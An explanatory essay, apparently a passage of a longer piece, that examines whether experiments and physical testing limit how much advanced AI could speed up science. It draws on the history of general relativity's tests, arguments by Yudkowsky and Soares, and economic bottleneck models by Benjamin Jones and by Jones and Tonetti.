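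*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The guide adds that many of these limits *should* be outside, which makes the argument partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. A government can quickly change a rule about experiments, for good or ill, but it cannot make cells divide faster by passing a law. Limits set by rules are real, but they are a less reliable basis than physical limits for predicting the speed of progress over several decades.

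### A perfect reasoner with few observations

A more abstract argument applies to any mind, whether animal, human or machine. Each receives a limited stream of observations and chooses from a limited set of actions. A perfect reasoner would always choose the best action it could know about. But if an ordinary reasoner's choice is already 95% as good, perfect reasoning would improve on it by only about 5%.

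An infinitely clever peasant in Russia in 1900, with a peasant's knowledge and tools, might think of a slightly better way to plough. He would have to wait for harvests, perhaps for decades, to find out whether it was better, because the weather changes the yield every year. Cleverness wouldn't be enough to invent artificial fertiliser either, at least not the kind made from synthetic ammonia, for which Haber needed measurements of the reaction's equilibrium and high-pressure machines that he couldn't get without BASF's money.

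The part about harvests is weaker than it looks. Suppose the new method raises the yield by 5%, while the weather typically moves it up or down by 20%. The error of an average over n years is then 20%/√n, so the peasant needs 64 years to bring it down to 2.5%, half the gain. He could instead plough two neighbouring strips, one in each way, so that both get the same weather. If other chance differences between the strips are only about 5%, he reaches the same 2.5% error after four harvests, or after one harvest with four pairs of strips. He still wouldn't know how the method does in a drought, but better thinking would have cut the test from 64 years to one. It can't cut the test further because the crop has to grow.

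The 95% figure has a similar weakness, because small losses can multiply. If a project depends on 20 choices and the ordinary reasoner loses 5% of the remaining value at each one, the ordinary reasoner ends up with 36% of the possible result, and the perfect reasoner does 2.8 times as well. With 90 such choices, the perfect reasoner does about 100 times as well. Real choices do not always combine like this, but long engineering projects involve a great many choices.

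A modern computing system is also in a much better position than the peasant, because it can read the published results of a vast number of experiments and order materials from a laboratory by email. The argument is strongest where few people have measured anything, or where the useful actions need equipment that nobody has.

### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the opposite end. He assumes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that someone can do with a computer. Then he asks what would hold science back. Leaving aside fields such as mathematics, where the whole loop can run inside a computer, he expects four things to become scarce:

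- **Selection:** deciding which questions and proposals deserve more work.
- **Physical access:** getting time on instruments, and the specimens to put in them.
- **Validation:** working out which claims the evidence supports, and how firmly.
- **Institutional choice:** deciding whether to act on a claim or accept a risk, and who answers for the decision.

His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The programme picks six to make but has instrument time to measure only two. Someone then has to connect the measurements to calibration records, the way the samples were made and the assumptions in the models before anyone can declare a material successful.

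The quality of those two materials would depend almost entirely on selection. Suppose quality follows the exponential distribution from Evenson and Kislev's sugarcane model. If the simulations rank the candidates perfectly and the programme follows the ranking, one of the two is the best of 10,000, about 9.8 units above the bottom of the distribution. If the simulations are worthless, the two are in effect chosen at random, and the better one averages 1.5 units. The physical bottleneck is the same in both cases, but proposing a million candidates instead of 10,000 would add about 4.6 units in the first and nothing in the second.

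Producing more candidates can do harm when the check is imperfect. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier studied AI systems that kept writing solutions to programming tasks until an automatic checker accepted one. With a slightly imperfect checker, performance in many realistic settings started to fall after about ten attempts. Each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get through. DeBardeleben worries about a related failure, in which every proposal looks sensible but all rest on the same mistaken assumption. He wants facilities to reserve some time for experiments that could overturn such assumptions.

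He also raises a serious objection to his own argument, which is that selecting and validating are largely reasoning, so capable agents should reduce the effort they take as well. He answers that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something inference cannot supply. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy must come from an institution.

This answer holds, but it shortens DeBardeleben's list of what stays scarce. Once reasoning is abundant, ranking proposals and analysing results should be abundant too, so only physical access and the right to decide would stay scarce. He does cite evidence that selection is hard: in one test of ranking scientific hypotheses, the better of two automated methods was still far from reliable. But the test used present models, and his premise is that much better ones exist. Selection would still be difficult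 where aims conflict, for instance when one experiment would teach the most and another would help with an urgent problem. Someone has to choose, but that need not take long. He also allows that agents might run low-risk experiments on their own, and be given more freedom as evidence about them accumulates.

### Twofold or a hundredfold

All of this is a good case against instant progress, but a much weaker guide to how fast progress could be. Kelly himself hopes a very capable AI would significantly accelerate discovery, and expects it to ask questions no human would. He doesn't say how large the acceleration would be, and his argument gives no way to estimate it.

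An imaginary project needs two years to build its apparatus and then ten rounds of work, one after another. Each round takes six months of thinking and six months of testing. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 7 years | 1.7 |
| Two rounds are enough | 3 years | 4 |
| The designers find a version that existing apparatus can test | 1 year | 12 |
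| A two-week measurement shows how the six-month test would end | 4 weeks | About 150 |

Every row includes physical tests, so someone could accept Kelly's whole argument and still expect any of these speed-ups. The speed-up in the last row is the hardest to achieve, because somebody must already have run enough six-month tests to know that the two-week measurement is reliable. If nobody has, the project needs at least another six months to find out, even if it runs all the tests at once. The speed-up then drops from about 150 to about 20.

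## The view that better thinking reduces the number of tests

Needing fewer or shorter tests saves time that faster thinking alone cannot save. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, expect a very capable AI to save time this way routinely. They make the case in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

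They accept the logic of Amdahl's law and illustrate it with a shopping trip, where a faster ride does not shorten the time spent in the shop. They argue that science is less rigid than shopping, because a thinker waiting for results can look for ways to need fewer of them.

### Six ways to save tests

Sometimes the answer is already in old data. Finding it there removes the need to acquire materials, build and test, but only if someone has measured the right thing accurately enough. In 1911 the Berlin astronomer Erwin Freundlich hoped to learn from photographs of past eclipses whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Crispino and Paolantonio (2020), in *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun*, relate that an American observatory sent him copies, but he could conclude nothing from them. The astronomer who took them had warned him that the exposures were too short and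 the fields too small, which better thinking could not fix.

A fast physical test can also replace a slow one, but only after enough slow tests have shown that the fast one predicts their results.

Many quick, unreliable tests can replace one good test if there is enough equipment to run them at the same time. If each test gives the right yes-or-no answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, 25 tests are no better than one. British astronomers met both kinds of error when they photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919. As Will (2014) explains in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, turbulence in the air shifts each star's image at random, and averaging over many images removes most of that error. But one telescope at Sobral, in Brazil, apparently changed its focal length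 just before the eclipse became total, perhaps because the Sun had heated it, and this spoiled all 19 of its plates.

Another option is to run several tests in one and work out afterwards what caused what. This reduces building and testing but adds work to the adjustment stage, which is worthwhile when thinking takes little time or money. Statisticians have designed experiments like this since the 1920s. Suppose a chemist wants to know what each of seven additives does to a catalyst. Testing the plain catalyst and then each additive by itself takes eight runs. The chemist can instead test eight carefully chosen mixtures, with each additive in four of them. An additive's effect is then the average result of the four runs with it minus the average of the four without it, and the typical error is half as large as when testing each additive by itself. Matching that accuracy with the original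 method would mean doing each of its eight runs four times, for a total of 32. Testing mixtures can mislead if the additives strongly affect one another, as they may well do in a catalyst.

Better analysis also recovered some information from the spoiled plates. In 1979 astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured them with a modern machine and software. They got a deflection of 1.55 ± 0.34 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), which is consistent with Einstein's theory, though with a large error.

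Faster equipment shortens every later trial. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI ordering a single bacterium with the genes for all the drugs it wants, instead of ordering each drug separately, or ordering a bacterium that responds to radio signals. These are only suggestions, and each would need its own cycle of trials. Their real example is the Human Genome Project, which finished early with the help of better equipment.

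The last of their six ways is to skip the test and build something that works however the open question turns out. This makes the design more complicated, and it works only if one of the designer's guesses is right. If the guesses on each question have a 90% chance of including the right answer, a device that depends on six independent questions has a 53% chance of working.

Their example is GPS. They write that its satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The physicist Neil Ashby gives a different account in *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*. In 1977 the satellite NTS-2 carried a caesium clock and a device that could correct its rate for relativity. People expected the clock to need a correction but were unsure of its size, or even its direction. They ran the clock for about 20 days, found that it gained 442.5 parts in a million million,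 or 38 microseconds a day, and then switched on the correction. The flexible design let them launch before they knew what correction was needed, but they still did the test.

How much people test also depends on what a test costs. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast software, which engineers change and try out constantly, with space probes, which engineers try to get exactly right before launch. Probe engineers also pack in as many experiments as they can, along with general equipment they can control from the ground, so that they can try a new idea without waiting for a new spacecraft. The contrast is a good reason not to treat the number of trials as fixed. However, much of what replaces a launch is cheaper physical testing, such as shaking the craft on test stands and running it in vacuum chambers, rather than thought.

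### How much one test can teach

Someone who can afford only a few tests should choose the ones likely to teach the most. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which a test reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty, in bits, is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possibility and Σ means adding up over all of them. Suppose a reactor has failed, and the cause is A, B, C or D with equal probability. The uncertainty is then 2 bits.

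| Test | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Shows whether the cause is one of A and B | 1 bit |
| Shows whether the cause is A | 0.81 bits |
| Shows whether the cause is one of A and B, but is wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Gives the same result whatever the cause | 0 bits |

The test for A alone has a one in four chance of identifying the cause. Otherwise, three causes remain, which leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty. On average, 1.19 bits remain, so the test gains 0.81 bits. No yes-or-no test can gain more than one bit on average, so halving the candidates each time is the best such tests can do.

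If time is short, the gain per day matters more than the gain per test. Suppose the perfect test of A and B takes ten days and the unreliable one takes one day. The unreliable test provides about five times as much gain per day at first. Repeating it helps as long as its errors are independent.

All these figures depend on the list of causes and their probabilities. Bosch first blamed nitrogen for his burst tubes because hydrogen looked harmless in the literature. If he had done this calculation, he would have given hydrogen a low probability and might well still have tested for nitrogen first.

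### What Einstein could know before the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. They write that eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new data, at the 1919 eclipse. In their view, the wait did not hold up any real progress, because old data on Mercury had already shown that the theory was correct.

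Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning, but nineteenth-century astronomers had found an excess that Einstein's contemporaries put at 45 arcseconds a century, give or take 5. In November 1915 Einstein derived the extra turn per orbit, in radians:

ε = 24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²))

Here a is half the length of the ellipse, T is the time Mercury takes to orbit the Sun, c is the speed of light, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had no number left to adjust.

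Scientists often trust a theory more when it predicts something new, because a theorist can fit a theory to facts that are already known. Yudkowsky and Soares call this rule a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, raises a related puzzle for philosophers. If people are already certain of a fact, applying the formula doesn't raise their confidence in a theory that explains it. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) discusses Mercury as an example. The puzzle seems to be more a fault in that use of the formula than a reason to ignore Mercury as evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right on this point.

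Their dates are less convincing. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The eight years make sense only if they start in 1911, when he first calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight and got half the value his finished theory gave.

He had found 0.83 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun (0.875 with modern constants). According to Will, the calculation was correct as far as it went, but it left out the curvature of space, which doubles the bending. In modern notation,

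deflection = (1 + γ)/2 × 1.75 arcseconds

where γ (gamma) measures how much a mass curves space. In general relativity γ is 1, while the 1911 calculation amounts to setting it to 0. Gunnar Nordström's rival theory of 1913 predicted no bending at all. Capable physicists thus reasoned their way to three different answers, and in 1913, as Weinstein points out, no available observation could decide between Nordström's theory and Einstein's.

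Astronomers tried to measure the bending of starlight in Brazil in 1912, but it rained. In 1914, war and clouds prevented the measurement in the Russian Empire. Crispino and Paolantonio note that a successful measurement would have contradicted Einstein's prediction at the time. It might also have helped him, since a deflection twice as large as he predicted would have shown him early on that his theory was missing something.

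Einstein had also tried the Mercury test before. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how he and his friend Michele Besso applied a draft of the theory to the planet in June 1913. They first got 1,821 arcseconds a century, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to this number. With the correct mass, the draft gave 18 arcseconds, less than half of what he needed. He kept quiet about the result and went on with the draft, which Janssen and Renn consider perfectly rational. Before the 1914 eclipse, he wrote in a letter that he no longer doubted that the whole system was correct, whether or not the observation succeeded. He abandoned the draft's equations in 1915.

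This history partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Weinstein attributes Einstein's loyalty to the draft largely to another mistake, a 1913 calculation that wrongly showed the theory could handle rotation. Einstein found the error only in autumn 1915. In 1912 he had considered equations close to the final ones, then dropped them. A better thinker with the same data might therefore have finished a few years sooner. But Einstein was also sure of his draft, so his confidence in his reasoning was a poor substitute for a check.

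The 1919 eclipse measurements agreed with general relativity less precisely than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. The two expeditions measured deflections of 1.60 ± 0.31 and 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds, which favour the 1.75 predicted by general relativity over the Newtonian 0.87. Eclipse measurements improved very little in the following decades. Will thinks scientists lost interest in the theory from the 1920s until the 1960s partly because it lacked firm tests, so the shortage of good data may have held up progress.

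Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in under a day by putting clocks on satellites. That is plausible, since an atomic clock can easily show a gain of 38 microseconds, but nobody had atomic clocks or satellites in 1915.

### How much a short video could reveal

Yudkowsky had made a much bolder claim in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might think another theory more likely.

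The argument is that the basic laws of physics are short when written as equations, so a mind with enough computing power could list all the short laws and check them against the video. In an idealised method called Solomonoff induction, each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its starting probability. A law that takes 20 more bits to state than its rival therefore starts out about a million times less likely. Twenty bits of evidence in its favour would make up the difference, and a video contains millions of bits.

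A computational physicist replied on the forum LessWrong in 2023 that far too many theories fit a few frames of video. Some arithmetic supports this. Three frames give three heights, which are just enough to determine a starting height, a starting speed and one acceleration, so no data is left to check a law of gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, but over a fall of two metres it changes by only about six parts in ten million. Einstein's corrections are around one part in a billion, and both effects are far too small for a webcam to detect.

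In the discussion below the reply, one defender of Yudkowsky argued that relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory. Einstein's equations are also short, and they give nearly the same results for everyday objects, so a falling apple is no evidence against them. The physicist answered that Newton's law needs fewer symbols and is far easier to compute. The defender correctly objected that a law can be simple to state and still hard to compute. But if two theories predict the same pixels, more video doesn't change their relative odds, so the superintelligence could keep relativity as a candidate but would have no reason to rank it higher.

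The apple and its surroundings might contain other clues, such as clues about the chemistry that makes apples possible. Nobody knows how much a vastly better mind could infer from them. To develop technology, though, an engineer has to know which theory to use, so a list that includes the right one is not enough.

Even the geniuses in Yudkowsky's story need more data. They spend ten years studying a picture of about four million bits from another universe, and two theories survive. The first 128 bits of a second picture are enough to show which theory is right. This is a more believable account of what good thinking can do. Long preparation greatly reduces the amount of new data they need, but they still need some.

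### Designs that wait for tools

Drexler proposed two ways of thinking ahead of what anyone can build. He calls one of them exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physical law what technology could do, whether or not the tools exist yet. His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed early in the twentieth century that rockets could leave the Earth. The formula is

v = u × ln(M/m)

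where v is the speed gained, u is the speed of the exhaust, and M and m are the rocket's mass with and without fuel. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 km/s reaches an orbital speed of 8 km/s if it weighs about 7.4 times as much full as empty. Tsiolkovsky could know that without a test. He published his analysis in 1903, and the first satellite went up in 1957.

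Drexler's other idea, design-ahead, is to finish designs before anyone has the tools to make them. If the tools take ten years to develop and the designs take five, doing both at once saves five years. The designs are still untested when the tools arrive, so any that fail have to be revised and tested again. Design-ahead should therefore work best where engineers already trust their calculations.

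In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physical law allows the advanced nanotechnology Drexler describes, in which machines build products with atomic precision. But he says that this tells us very little about how soon it will come, and that Drexler gives no good reason to expect it suddenly. In 2013, 27 years after Drexler's first book, Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, those percentages imply about 63 to 243 more years. A commenter objected that the estimate assumes human minds do the work. The objection is fair, since AI might change the pace.

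### A year of thinking in a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen considers how useful extra thinking time would be. He imagines a sealed chamber, taken from a Japanese cartoon, in which people live through a year while one day passes outside. They can't send for anything or receive news until the year is over. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. Researchers would run out of materials, go without their colleagues' criticism and waste months on mistakes that one email could have prevented. They would also age a year for every day that passed outside.

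Some of the best uses he finds for the chamber's extra time are slow tests. Someone could leave a product inside to see how it ages, or run experiments on ageing in primates if people were willing to stay inside and look after the animals. A 10,000-year durability test would take 10,000 days outside, or about 27 years.

Gwern then argues that a human mind copied into a computer and run 365 times faster would escape many of these limits. It could use the internet, order materials and work on other tasks while it waited, and it wouldn't age. This is a good answer to people who picture an AI as cut off from the world. But a one-month test would feel like 30 years to such a mind, and switching tasks would let it finish more projects but wouldn't shorten the test.

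*Think Twice* (2013), an unsigned reply to Kelly's essay on thinkism, goes further and suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. It cites historical inventions that seem to have been delayed for lack of an idea. For example, the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Such cases are evidence that people overlook things, though they are easier to spot once everyone knows which idea worked.

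The reply also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from an image of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew his face, and picking one face out of a thousand familiar ones takes only about 10 bits. Drawing a stranger's face would take far more. A reasoner likewise needs little new data when it already knows most of the answer, but in a new field it may not know that much.

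The best-supported savings are therefore the least spectacular. Combining tests and running weak ones in parallel both rely on well-understood statistics, and engineers can often check whether the required conditions hold. Rereading old data worked for Mercury and failed for the eclipse plates, and it is hard to predict which will happen. A fast substitute for a slow test can save a great deal once slow tests have shown that it works. The radio-controlled bacteria, the physics learned from a webcam and the hundredfold cut in experiments are conjectures. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how many tests a better thinker would save in a typical project. Measured figures are rare, though the sugarcane breeders did report a five- to sevenfold reduction.

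## The view that the slowest stage governs the whole

Economists usually divide research into tasks rather than counting tests. They look at how much money goes to each kind of task and estimate how much faster progress would be if machines did some of them extremely well. Their estimates range from a few per cent to no limit. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about how far plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

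### Benjamin Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, all of them necessary. People can do every task and machines can do some. Microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators count as machines, along with AI. Three quantities then decide how fast a field moves on a given budget:

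- the share of tasks that machines do, here called g
- how good the machines are at those tasks, on average
- the strength of the bottlenecks, a negative number θ (unrelated to the θ in the sugarcane model). The further θ is below zero, the more a shortage of one kind of work holds back the whole project.

If the laboratory spends its budget in the best possible way, the rate of progress is

progress = k × D / (g × a^b + (1 − g) × h^b)^(1/b)

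where D is the budget, a is the cost of one unit of work on a machine task, h is the same for a human task, and k depends on how hard the field is. The exponent b is θ/(θ − 1), which lies between 0 and 1. Better machines lower a.

When θ = −1, b is 1/2. When tasks can't replace one another at all, θ is minus infinity and b is 1. The bracket is then the average cost of a task, and progress is proportional to the budget divided by that cost.

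Let s be the share of spending that goes to machines. If the machines get 1% better, the laboratory can get the same work from them for about 1% less money. That frees s% of its budget, so progress rises by about s%. Labour accounts for around two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, which leaves at most a third for machines. A 1% improvement in all of them would therefore speed up progress by about 0.33%.

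Larger improvements bring less than this rule suggests, because the machines' share of spending falls as they get cheaper to use. Each term in the bracket is proportional to the money spent on that kind of task. Machines that are λ times better shrink their own term by a factor of λ^b and leave the human term alone, so

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s × λ^(−b))^(1/b)

If λ is infinite, the machine term vanishes, and what remains is the ceiling:

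ceiling = 1 / (1 − s)^(1/b)

Suppose half of the spending goes to tasks that machines cannot do. With θ = −1, machines four times better make progress 1.8 times faster, machines a hundred times better make it 3.3 times faster, and infinitely good machines make it 4 times faster. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, progress can be at most 2 times faster, however good the machines are.

The difference comes from two effects. Free machine work releases half the budget, so the laboratory can do twice as much of everything else, which doubles progress for any θ. With θ = −1, progress doubles again because unlimited machine work makes each unit of human work twice as productive. For example, unlimited calculation might let a laboratory learn twice as much from each test.

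When b is 1, the speed-up formula is Amdahl's law with shares of money in place of shares of time. Benjamin Jones links Amdahl's law to θ = −1, because a computer's overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. The two statements are compatible because the harmonic mean gives a ceiling of 2 if resources stay where they are, and moving money in his model raises that ceiling to 4.

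### When the money cannot move

It is a large assumption that money saved on calculation can speed up testing in the trial loop. A laboratory can use the savings to buy a second test rig, but it can't pay to make a one-month test finish in a week.

Economists usually measure the strength of bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In this model σ = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5. The table gives the ceilings when half of the spending becomes infinitely productive.

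| σ | θ | Ceiling if the freed money moves to the other tasks | Ceiling if the other tasks get nothing extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | None | None |

The 1 in the top right corner means no gain. This case is similar to the project whose designers work while the test rig is busy, where infinitely fast thinking saved only the first four weeks.

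The right-hand column also gives the most that thinking could increase what each test achieves. At σ = 0.5, with half of the spending on testing, unlimited thought could cut the number of tests by half at most. The sugarcane breeders' saving was much larger, at five- to sevenfold. For the model to fit that saving at σ = 0.5, growing the seedlings would have to be a fifth of the cost or less, which seems unlikely for a programme that raised thousands of plants. Perhaps σ was higher in their case, or perhaps the model fits it badly, since the breeders changed how they chose plants rather than doing more of the same kind of thinking. Either way, it would be unwise to apply one value of σ to all research.

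### Breadth against brilliance

Benjamin Jones's own examples mostly use θ = −1 and a machine share of one third. They let the money move.

| What changes | Progress becomes |
|---|---|
| Everything other than labour becomes infinitely productive | 2.25 times faster |
| Only half of it does, because AI can't replace the rest | 1.44 times faster |
| Machines get no better, but go from half of the tasks to all of them | 2.25 times faster |
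| Machines become infinitely good and take over a quarter of the human tasks | 4 times faster |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of the human tasks | 225 times faster |

He concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To make progress ten times faster, AI would have to take over roughly half of the tasks people now do, even if it were infinitely good at them. If it took over 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as now for the same speedup, and at 80%, about ten times. He applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If more than half of the tasks people now do can't be done inside a computer, such a country would not make research ten times faster.

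The figure of 225 assumes that all the existing machines, including the telescopes and the centrifuges, become infinitely productive too. If half of the spending on equipment and materials stays as productive as it is now, the same formula gives 18. The drop measures how much the physical stages matter once most of the thinking is free.

These figures apply to the moment when the machines improve. If each advance makes the next one harder, as it has for computer chips, the growth rate later falls back. Benjamin Jones also points to a double bottleneck, in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy, so a tenfold acceleration in a few sciences would raise living standards by much less than ten times.

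In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, he compared research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, suggested ten times as many stable materials as people had known, which in his picture put labels on a great many doors. Researchers still have to do many other tasks to find out whether a given material is useful.

### A formula without a ceiling

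Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, start from similar stages and get a very different result. In their model, new knowledge grows in proportion to the existing knowledge, the number of scientists and a productivity ω (omega), where

ω = α × β × γ × δ

The four factors are the productivities of finding questions, having ideas, designing and testing. Multiplying any one of them by a thousand multiplies ω by a thousand, whatever the other three are, so the formula sets no upper limit on how much improving a single factor can raise ω.

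Suppose that four stages each take a quarter of the spending, and designing becomes 1,000 times better:

| Formula | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Stages cannot replace one another (σ = 0) | 1.33 |
| θ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | 1.74 |
| Weighted product, each stage counting for a quarter (σ = 1) | 5.6 |
| Plain product, as in *AI in Science* | 1,000 |

The machines are equally good in all four rows. The choice of formula alone changes the answer by a factor of 750.

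Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to remain necessary, and they warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back the total for a long time. They would call a doubling of economic growth from 2% to 4% transformational, and they don't predict anything close to a thousandfold increase. But simply multiplying the stages together captures bottlenecks only weakly, because poor testing lowers the total without limiting how much better designing can raise it.

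The right formula depends on what better designing does. If it only produces candidates faster, they wait longer to be tested, and the first row of the table is roughly right. If it raises the share of candidates that pass, multiplying makes sense, because twice the success rate gives twice as many successes from the same number of tests. That gain is limited because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Perfect designing would multiply successes by 1,000 if one design in 1,000 works now, but only by 5 if one in five does.

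The possible gain is therefore largest where people now fail most often. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) puts the number of drug-like molecules at about 10^60, far too many to test. He considers design the stage of drug discovery where AI is now strongest, and expects AI to do best where there is a clear goal to train on and enough data. He treats choosing which disease target to pursue as a separate stage, and even a perfect molecule fails if the target is wrong.

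### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, apply the idea of bottlenecks to all production, including the production of ideas. They call the bottlenecks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the model works like this:

1. Producing anything takes many tasks, with σ well below 1.
2. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.
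3. A fixed share of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people.
4. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

The last step makes growth speed up, while the tasks still left to people slow it down.

For their estimates, the economists needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over since 1950. No statistical office records this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far each had been automated. The tool's estimates of the automated share for American private business were 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Together with data on output and wages, these estimates implied that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. If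 firms had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

The result depends heavily on the AI's estimates. If automation was only half as fast as the AI estimated, the lower bound falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The broad finding is still plausible, because improving a machine at one task brings smaller and smaller gains until it, or another machine, can do the next task.

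The March 2026 version of the paper has two scenarios for the future, and Charles Jones (2026) gave newer figures for both in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth rises from 2% a year towards 3% over several decades, and incomes in 2060 are about 15% higher than if growth had stayed steady. In the March version, the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or must leave 3% of them to people.

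In the other scenario, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, when incomes are about three times as high as they would be under steady growth. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income means the model no longer describes anything real. The scenario starts with growth of 4.7% a year, which is already more than twice the long-run American rate.

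A simpler calculation has had more attention. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay, reports that replacing all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%. This figure appears in the right-hand column of the table of ceilings, at σ = 0.2. It assumes that the other half of the economy gets no extra people or equipment. If all the freed resources could move there and be equally useful, the gain would be about 138%. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so 19% may be a fair guess for the first few years, but it is too low as a long-run limit.

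### Evidence on how far inputs replace one another

No study cited in these models measures how well more thinking can make up for less physical testing, though that matters most for the trial loop. The available evidence is about other pairs of inputs.

The closest study is by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, from 2019. Jones reports that they estimated θ separately in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, found it negative in all of them, and got about −1 for the median field. But they used differences between people, so they measured how far one researcher makes up for another. A simulation may make up for a missing measurement better or worse than a brilliant chemist makes up for a mediocre colleague.

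For ordinary production, Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that found a mean elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because firms can respond to a wage rise by giving whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. They set σ to 0.3 in March and to 0.2 in a later version of the paper.

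They also point out that the share of American private-business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If σ is below 1, the share should fall as computing power grows, because people cannot put the extra computing to good enough use to make up for its falling price.

Benjamin Jones makes a similar comparison for research. He says that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that calculation alone can speed up economics only so much. It is weaker evidence about better judgment, because faster matrix inversion doesn't help anyone choose which regression to run, whereas an AI might. Jones suggests measuring θ directly by giving teams different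 amounts of help with particular tasks and seeing how much more they achieve.

### Disputes over the assumptions

An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), also points out how much these arguments depend on a small σ. It adds that even if regulation or a preference for human-made goods kept large parts of the economy from being automated, output could still rise massively before growth slowed. Models with a ceiling allow such a rise, though even a ceiling of 225 eventually limits output.

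Dominic Coey's blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that little in the Jones and Tonetti model is specific to AI. In the model, an idea improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but in reality a bottleneck attracts effort because removing it is so valuable. BASF's engineers, for instance, spent years on steel and compressors because these held up everything else. This is a good criticism of the model but a weaker one of its forecasts, because firms were already working on bottlenecks throughout the period the economists' data cover, so the measured pace of automation includes that effort.

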